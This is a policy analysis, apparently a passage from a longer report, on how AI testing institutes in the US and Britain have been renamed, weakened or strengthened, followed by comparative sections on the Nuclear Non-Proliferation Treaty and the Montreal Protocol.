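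The centre gained better access to models in May, when it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, as Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Also in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the new agreements without explanation, but two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that its testing continued.

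On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The centre already did similar work. But the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop the classified tests, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Later that month, officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026), but it still wasn't publishing in November.

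Some secrecy may be reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computer systems could help attackers, and companies may share more with testers who keep quiet. But the centre could leave the dangerous details out of a public report. If it publishes nothing, outsiders can't judge whether its tests are any good or whether the government ignored a warning.

Events in June suggested that the centre had little influence. The Commerce Department, which the centre is part of, imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. The centre had apparently tested the technology days before the withdrawal, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the test results mattered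 little.

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director has also served as acting head since then.

### The "Super Intelligence" order and the White House

On 29 September, the day of the White House Accord, Trump signed an order telling executive branch officials to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" as far as the law permits. The order says that they "will not acknowledge" the old terms. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced "The Era of Super Intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* points out that scientists already use the word to mean AI that is better than humans at every mental task. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

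The new name did not change the centre's work, but the changes to its staff could matter much more. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report in *The Information* that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with each other.

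The move might help the centre, whose main problem in June was that the president's advisers took little notice of it, because testers who work nearby are harder to overlook. A White House official told *The Information* that the reason for the change was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political staff will tone down or bury findings that the industry dislikes. The informal arrangement adds to this risk because it is unclear who can overrule a test result, and without published reports, few outsiders would know if someone did.

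The centre also has to share its area of work with the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders Trump named run or help run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research programme and the government's personnel office (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). None of the force's named leaders comes from the Commerce Department.

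### The British institute

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would work on criminal misuse.

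The institute's mandate narrowed, but bias had never been the main part of its work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published ten months after the renaming, still covered people's emotional reliance on chatbots and the possibility of humans losing control of advanced systems, neither of which is a security problem in the usual sense.

The British institute grew from about 30 technical staff in the spring of 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, when it reported funding of £66 million a year. Transformer estimates that it has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff, while ABC News puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. The funding estimates differ because Transformer includes a federal loan, which raises the American total this year from $10 million to about $15 million. Both imply a British budget of $80–90 million, roughly equal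 to £66 million.

The British institute has also kept publishing. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for testing models, which other testers now use. By the time of the trends report it had tested more than 30 models and found a way around the safeguards of every system it examined. This had become harder in some cases. Its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

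The developers evidently find the tests useful. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. Some of the American centre's work is classified, so the comparison may be unfair to it. The British institute is also better connected within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

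The British institute still can't demand access to a model or block its release. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that most of the leading developers had not given it access before release, even though they had agreed to such testing at Bletchley Park. Access has since improved a great deal but remains voluntary. Nearly all the companies concerned are American, and a foreign developer in a dispute with the British government could stop sending its models.

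### The international network

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with the United States as its first chair. Members share methods and run joint tests, such as checking whether evaluators in different countries get the same results from the same model. In December 2025, they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator.

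The network's new name omits both "safety" and "institutes". This made it easier for the US government, which had just dropped both words itself, to remain a member. The network had little authority to lose in any case, because unlike the International Atomic Energy Agency, it has no inspectors and no treaty behind it. Its value depends on what the national bodies are willing to share.

### Relabelling, dilution or growth?

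| | American centre, 2024 to late 2026 | British institute, 2024 to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Similar tasks, with more on Chinese models; other agencies lead the new classified tests | More on security and crime, nothing on bias or free speech |
| Budget | $10 million a year throughout, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | About £66 million a year by 2025 |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number; two directors gone in 2026 | From about 30 technical staff to more than 100 |
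| Unreleased models | Agreements with two developers, then at least five | Patchy at first, now regular |
| Published evaluations | Several up to April 2026, none since June | Continuing |
| Influence | Marginal in the main decisions of June 2026 | Developers report its findings; senior staff advise ministers |

Renaming the American institute in 2025 changed little else about it. The changes in 2026 weakened it, although it gained access to more companies' models. It tells the public less than it did in 2024 and has lost part of its role to other agencies. A flat budget also covers less of the testing needed each year, because there are more models and they can do more. Britain's institute grew, but it dropped some subjects on which it had done little work.

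Both bodies have survived a change of government. Jordan and Moore found that scholars often treat this as the minimum for a durable policy. But the American centre's survival is very weak evidence that it still does what its founders wanted.

### Putting the American centre into law

Congress has not formally authorised the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress funds it, but no statute requires it to exist or defines its duties. Lutnick could therefore rename it by announcement, and officials could end its public reports by instruction. The British institute is also an office inside a department, and ministers used the same freedom to expand it. The strength of such bodies depends largely on the support of the current government.

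H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the American centre a legal basis. Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with bipartisan support (U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026)). The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that went to committee, would require the Commerce Department to maintain a centre within NIST that evaluates American and foreign models. The White House would have to include the director in interagency discussions of AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts on salaries well above the normal government scale.

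The bill would restore "AI" to the name, making it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If enacted, it would take precedence over Trump's order, which applies only as far as the law permits.

But the bill would have prevented little of what happened in 2026. The commerce secretary would still appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so a future director could lose the job as quickly as Burns did. The director would decide whether to publish evaluations and could cite the statute if the White House objected, but a director who could be replaced at any time might not want to. The centre would have no regulatory power. It would need a company's consent to publish anything the company had given it, and no government in the United States could use that information to regulate the company. The section would expire five years after becoming law.

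Even a much older statute can't guarantee a working institution. Congress created the National Science Foundation by statute in 1950. In April 2026 the White House dismissed every member of its board, which left the foundation with no board, director or deputy director (Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026)). Abolishing the foundation would still take an act of Congress, and H.R. 9363 would give the AI centre that kind of protection for five years.

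The bill would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, about a quarter of the British budget, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer gives another reason, a House rule that currently stops such bills from exceeding $20 million. In July Kratsios told Obernolte that the centre would benefit from more resources, partly because its experts could earn far more in industry (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

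The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June, after adding work on standards for AI agents and on AI that does AI research. The bill then stalled and had not reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills for a vote in December (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late November Republicans still hoped to pass an AI package that would give the centre $100 million a year until 2029, and to do so before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Those figures match Obernolte's much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, not H.R. 9363.

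Combining the bills could keep the least controversial one from passing. The larger draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. Most Democrats oppose this and have little reason to accept it weeks before they take control of both chambers. Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is already rewriting another part of the package and may go ahead without him (Lau and colleagues). No floor vote on H.R. 9363 had been reported by early December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends, it lapses and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

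## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The House bill would give the American AI centre a legal basis for only five years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a time limit of 25 years, which its parties removed in 1995. It now has 191 parties, but they have failed three times in a row to agree on a joint statement about how the treaty is working. Since June 2025, inspectors have been unable to account for Iranian uranium that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

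### The exchange

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, provides the full text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. In a few short articles, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in exchange for civilian nuclear technology and disarmament talks.

| Article | Who it applies to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Don't give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them |
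| II | All other parties | Don't make or receive nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | All other parties, and exporters | Accept IAEA safeguards, and export nuclear material and specialised equipment only where safeguards apply |
| IV | All parties | Right to peaceful nuclear energy, and a duty to help share the technology |
| VI | All parties | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm |
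| X | All parties | Right to leave on three months' notice, with reasons |

Some of these promises are much more exact than others. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which use accounting and inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They cover all nuclear material in peaceful use under the state's control, and the safeguards agreement must take effect within 18 months of the start of talks. The five nuclear powers don't have to accept safeguards. Article VI requires parties only to "pursue negotiations in good faith", with no set date and no inspection of the results.

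Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the treaty never mentions uranium enrichment, which can produce both fuel for power stations and material for bombs. A member can therefore legally build an enrichment plant and accumulate uranium under inspection. It can then leave the treaty by giving three months' notice under Article X, and keep the plant.

### From 25 years to no time limit

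The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the treaty together and wanted it to be permanent. Italy and West Germany, among others, objected because they would be giving up nuclear weapons permanently without knowing whether inspections would hamper their nuclear industries, whether the United States would always defend them, or whether the nuclear powers would ever disarm.

The 25-year term was a compromise, but it favoured the side that wanted a permanent treaty. Article X required the members to meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They could not let it end at that point. Under the clause in the American AI bill, by contrast, the centre would lose its legal basis if Congress did nothing.

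Before the 1995 conference, the United States lobbied governments for an indefinite extension. Canada then collected signatures from more than 100 of them, a clear majority. A vote would still have left a large, unhappy minority, so Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who chaired the conference, put together a package based partly on South African proposals. It included more thorough reviews of the treaty every five years and a list of disarmament aims, among them a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Arab states disliked making the treaty permanent while Israel stayed outside it, and they got a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

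Governments have not kept these promises very well. They finished a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force because nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, haven't ratified it (Kimball, 2026, in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*). The Middle East zone doesn't exist. In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons could have insisted on a short extension and asked for results before the next one. Instead, they gave up that leverage and accepted a permanent treaty in return for commitments that nobody could enforce. Making the treaty permanent has helped it last, but it also removed one of the few reasons the nuclear powers had to keep their side of the exchange.

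### Why inspectors can count bomb material

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and concentrating that isotope usually takes thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and extracting it from the spent fuel takes a heavily shielded chemical plant. These facilities are expensive and hard to disguise, and they leave microscopic traces that inspectors can collect with a cotton swab.

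Inspectors can therefore check a declared plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each period they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − removals − closing stock

If the result is larger than measurement error can explain, nuclear material may be missing. The agency judges the size of a gap by the "significant quantity", roughly enough for a state to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

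The method is less reliable at very large plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1% in that amount would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore also uses cameras, seals and surprise visits. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

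### Adapting without changing the text

The treaty is extremely hard to amend. Under Article VIII, a majority of all parties must approve an amendment, including all five nuclear powers and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A majority that meets the same conditions must then ratify the amendment, which binds only the states that have ratified it. Governments have never amended the treaty and have instead filled its gaps with separate arrangements.

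India's test in May 1974 exposed a gap in export rules. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not joined the treaty, so the test did not violate it. The following year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London, including the Soviet Union and France, though France had not yet joined the treaty. The meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members published common guidelines in 1978 on what they would sell and under what conditions. In 1992 they agreed that a buyer without nuclear weapons would have to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including those unrelated to the sale.

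The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the group decides by consensus. It could adapt quickly because it had few members, all sellers with a shared interest, but they could also make exceptions. In 2008, under American pressure, they exempted India from the 1992 condition, although India still hadn't joined the treaty and had tested more weapons in 1998.

The other big gap was in the inspections. Iraq was a party to the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraqi scientists had been working on enrichment for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. Routine inspections checked the material that Iraq declared and gave the agency little chance of finding anything else.

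In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it has to give the agency much more information, including about research and the manufacture of centrifuges, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. The inspectors can take environmental samples to look for activities that the state hasn't declared. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but it remains voluntary, so the countries of most concern can refuse it or stop applying it. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, but never ratified it.

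### The record

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that by the 1970s there might be 15, 20 or 25 countries with nuclear weapons. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The first five had tested weapons before the treaty opened for signature, and Israel probably had one by then. Since 1970 only India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991.

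Kennedy's warning is a poor estimate of what would have happened without the treaty. He was describing a possibility, and forecasts at the time relied heavily on which countries would be able to build a bomb, though many of those countries turned out not to want one.

North Korea is the only party to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It joined in 1985 and gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, after the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two suspicious sites. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving, and argued that it didn't need to restart the notice period because it had served nearly all of it in 1993. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 12 February, but the parties as a group issued no statement on whether the withdrawal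 was valid (*UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011)). The UN's count of 191 parties still includes North Korea.

Inspections in the early 1990s helped reveal that North Korea was hiding something, but neither the treaty nor the Security Council stopped the country, and it tested its first bomb in October 2006. In November 2026 Rafael Grossi, the director general of the IAEA, told the agency's board that North Korea was extending its enrichment plant at Yongbyon and had finished the outside of the new building in late October (An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*).

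### Did the treaty prevent proliferation?

It's hard to tell how much of the non-proliferation record is due to the treaty, because states that don't want nuclear weapons are more likely to join. Sweden, for example, did research on a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s but had given up the idea by the time it ratified. In a simple comparison of members with non-members, Sweden's decision would count as an effect of the treaty.

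Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make treaty commitments, then compared members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members that seemed about equally willing. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but it isn't conclusive. A government's general attitude to treaties may not reflect its private views on nuclear weapons. The sample is also small, because few countries have ever had a serious nuclear weapons programme and hardly any have stayed outside the treaty since the 1990s.

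Other scholars give most of the credit to powerful states. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded to keep their own allies and clients from getting the bomb, because each found this easier and less risky if the other did the same. On this view, the treaty organised a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union, and smaller states accepted it largely because both superpowers were prepared to enforce it.

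In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons puts more weight on the United States alone. She argues that American governments persuaded, rewarded or pressed other states into joining the treaty and later supporting its extension and the Additional Protocol. Diplomacy was usually enough for states with close ties to the American-led order, while others wanted something in return or held out.

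Alliances may also explain why some states have not built nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could have built them decades ago, but the United States had promised to protect both. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), found that states with such guarantees were less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

South Korea shows why these causes are difficult to separate. It began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it feared that American troops would leave. It ratified the treaty in April 1975 but still tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. It dropped the purchase in early 1976 after the United States threatened their wider relationship. Ratification alone didn't end the attempt, and American pressure worked partly because South Korea depended on the alliance.

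Better evidence would come from cases where one cause changes and the others don't. If the treaty itself matters, states should become less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme after ratifying it, even when their alliances and their dependence on the United States stay the same. If security guarantees matter most, American allies should start to reconsider nuclear weapons when they doubt the guarantee, even if they have ratified the treaty. South Korea is again the most useful case to follow, because polls there show large majorities in favour of having nuclear weapons.

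Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that enforcement should weaken when relations between the great powers worsen. The evidence from Iran is mixed so far. Russia and China voted in September 2026 against referring Iran to the Security Council. But the Kremlin doesn't want Iran to leave the treaty, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). President Trump also says that he discussed with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November, how to keep Iran from getting the bomb (Sputnik's Chinese service, 2026). The three governments may still share that aim even if they can't agree on how to enforce it.

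The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, though less than one might expect from its 191 parties. Much of its effect came from making it easier for the powerful governments that backed it to put pressure on others, and without those backers it would have done much less. The United States could object to a South Korean plutonium plant more easily when South Korea had signed a promise not to build weapons, and inspectors provided evidence beyond what American spies had gathered.

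### Three conferences without agreement

The parties review the treaty every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. In 2015 the United States blocked the document over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone that Arab states had asked for in 1995. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. The 2026 conference, in New York, ended on 22 May with no agreement either (Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

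The main dispute in 2026 was over a paragraph that included the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Flatoff and Kimball report that the United States insisted on naming Iran, and Iran refused. As a state without nuclear weapons, Iran had already made this promise in Article II. Its delegates objected to being singled out, especially when the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

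The nuclear powers were just as reluctant to repeat their own obligations. Article VI requires negotiations on disarmament, but the final draft called only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), all five nuclear powers worked to remove the stronger wording. An early draft also included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, but the final draft did not (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

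The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, removed other disputed passages, including one on North Korea, in the hope of an agreement. He chose not to put the final draft to the conference and force the United States or Iran to reject it publicly. By then few delegates were enthusiastic about the document. The Iran paragraph was the most visible obstacle, but *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an observer's account of the last day, describes other disagreements that could also have blocked the draft.

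### Iran's position

On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it. An agreement signed in Cairo that September to restart inspections lasted ten weeks. This chronology comes from the agency's November 2026 report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published in Persian.

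Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, which gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, but they missed the deadline (Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026)). On 9 September the International Atomic Energy Agency's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The referral is largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

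Before the first attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90%, but reaching 60% takes most of the work. About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 988 of the other 993 atoms to reach 60%, and only about four more to reach 90%.

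Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where this uranium is. In the three months before the board met in November, the agency could inspect only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). It has never inspected the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency says it can't confirm that Iran hasn't diverted any material, which isn't evidence that it has. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding its damaged facilities. Iran's deputy foreign minister says inspectors can't return to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and the United States meets Iran's conditions (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

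Iran is still a party to the treaty. On 23 November its foreign ministry said Iran hadn't decided whether to leave, Sputnik reports. Even if Iran had given notice the next day, the treaty would bind it until late February 2027. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has said that the country might withdraw if attacks resume. Members of parliament have introduced withdrawal bills, and the head of parliament's security committee says parliament could pass one quickly if the leadership wanted it (Kommersant). An organisation of Iranian academics has drafted another bill under which an attack on nuclear sites would trigger withdrawal without a vote (ABNA's *اگر NPT جاسوسی کا ذریعہ بنے تو اس کی رکنیت پر نظرثانی*).

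Iran's ambassador to Pakistan said that the Iranian public increasingly wants to leave the treaty, and argued that membership had brought restrictions without tangible benefits (Tehran Times' *Iran-US message exchanges continue through Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*). His argument omits that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach before the bombing started. But other governments may notice that Iran was bombed after joining the treaty and accepting inspectors for decades, while North Korea has not been bombed since it left and built nuclear weapons.

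If Iran left the treaty, it would also lose its best legal argument for a right to enrich uranium, and it would appear to be announcing that it meant to build a bomb. By staying in while keeping inspectors out, Iran avoids both problems and can still threaten to withdraw. The treaty's membership figures therefore overstate how well the treaty is working.

### Dilution, or a treaty that works without documents?

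The parties also failed to agree on a final document in 1980, 1990 and 2005, though never before at three conferences in a row. Some of the greatest improvements came after the 1990 failure, when France, China and South Africa joined, the parties made the treaty permanent, and the agency developed the Additional Protocol. A final document requires consensus among 191 parties, so its success or failure mainly shows whether every government would accept the same text at the time. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out after the 2026 conference that the legal obligations remain (United Nations). Inspections also continue as before in most of the world.

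Elbahtimy calls this kind of reasoning "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty's strength depends on political authority and on members continuing to accept and invest in it. In his view, repeated failures show that the members no longer agree on what the treaty is for.

He is right that the divisions matter, but the missing documents are a poor measure of them. If the United States and Iran had agreed on the 2026 draft, inspectors would still be locked out of Iran's damaged sites, and the nuclear powers would have promised only dialogue. Kimball points out that for the first time since 1972 no agreement limits the American and Russian arsenals, and that none of the nuclear powers is negotiating to reduce its own. The wording of Article VI has not changed, but its commitment is being diluted in practice because the nuclear powers are doing less and less to carry it out.

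The promise not to acquire nuclear weapons has held up better. No party has announced withdrawal since 2003, and no new country has built a bomb since North Korea. Iran's compliance has collapsed, but even Iran says it accepts the ban on nuclear weapons, so this part of the treaty would probably count as moderately robust on Hasenclever and colleagues' scale.

That could change quickly if Iran left the treaty and built a bomb. Saudi Arabia is also a party, and its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would get a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

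## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have tightened it many times, whereas governments have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve the use of a few chemicals, and three years later they agreed to end that use entirely. They could move this quickly in part because the protocol lets them tighten existing controls without every parliament having to ratify the change.

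### The problem and the first commitments

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) don't burn and are barely toxic, which made them popular for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, turning the ozone into ordinary oxygen. It then passes that atom to a free oxygen atom and can react with ozone again. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way.

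The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could deplete the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. When governments met in Montreal two years later, researchers were still arguing about whether CFCs had caused this "ozone hole".

The commitments were modest. They covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Industrialised countries had to hold their use of the CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level in July 1993 and 50% in July 1998. Their use of halons only had to stop increasing. The 1987 version of Article 2 in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* even allowed the parties to cancel the cut to 50% by a two-thirds vote, if the majority accounted for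 at least two-thirds of consumption.

Halving emissions would not have stopped CFCs from building up. In the late 1980s the world released roughly 350,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs. The atmosphere then held around 5.5 million tonnes of it, and because CFC-11 lasts about 50 years there, natural processes removed about 110,000 tonnes a year. Half the emissions, 175,000 tonnes, would still have exceeded that amount.

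### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can change the protocol by adjustment or by amendment. An adjustment changes the limits or dates for chemicals the protocol already controls, and it binds every party without new ratification. An amendment can add chemicals or create new duties, but it binds only the states that ratify it.

Under Article 2, in the text published by Japan's industry ministry (METI), the secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try for consensus, but if that fails they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. In 1987 that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption, which gave the biggest users a veto. A 1990 amendment replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the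 rest. The parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus so far, but the possibility of a vote makes it harder for one country to hold out.

An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the parties. A government that opposed it then has to comply or leave the treaty.

The parties used this procedure to tighten the limits on CFC-11. In London in June 1990, they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. The new schedule took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties moved the phase-out forward to 1996. The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical industrialised country that used 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 1986.

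| Schedule | Limits for industrialised countries, as a share of 1986 use | Tonnes allowed from 1995 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | 405,000 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 145,000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | 25,000 |

The limits applied to the five original CFCs together, weighted by how much ozone each destroys, so a country could use more CFC-11 if it used less of the others. The parties also allowed exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Even so, two adjustments cut the permitted amount by about 94% before the first reduction in the 1987 schedule was due.

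Some adjustments are much smaller. The Copenhagen amendment capped hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products and do less damage to ozone. A country's limit was its 1989 use of HCFCs plus 3.1% of its 1989 use of CFCs. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, from 1995, lowered the 3.1% to 2.8%. For a country that had used 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 1,000 of HCFCs, this lowered the limit from 4,100 to 3,800.

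The parties have often used both procedures at the same meeting. In 1997, for example, they adopted three decisions on adjustments and a separate amendment, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997). The amendment required countries to license their imports and exports of controlled chemicals, which an adjustment could not have done.

| Meeting | Changes by adjustment | Changes by amendment |
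|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons to end by 2000 | More chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride; the Multilateral Fund |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons to end by 1994 and CFCs by 1996 | HCFCs and methyl bromide, a pesticide |
| Montreal, 1997 | Earlier end for methyl bromide | Import and export licences |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs to end about ten years earlier | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None | Hydrofluorocarbons |

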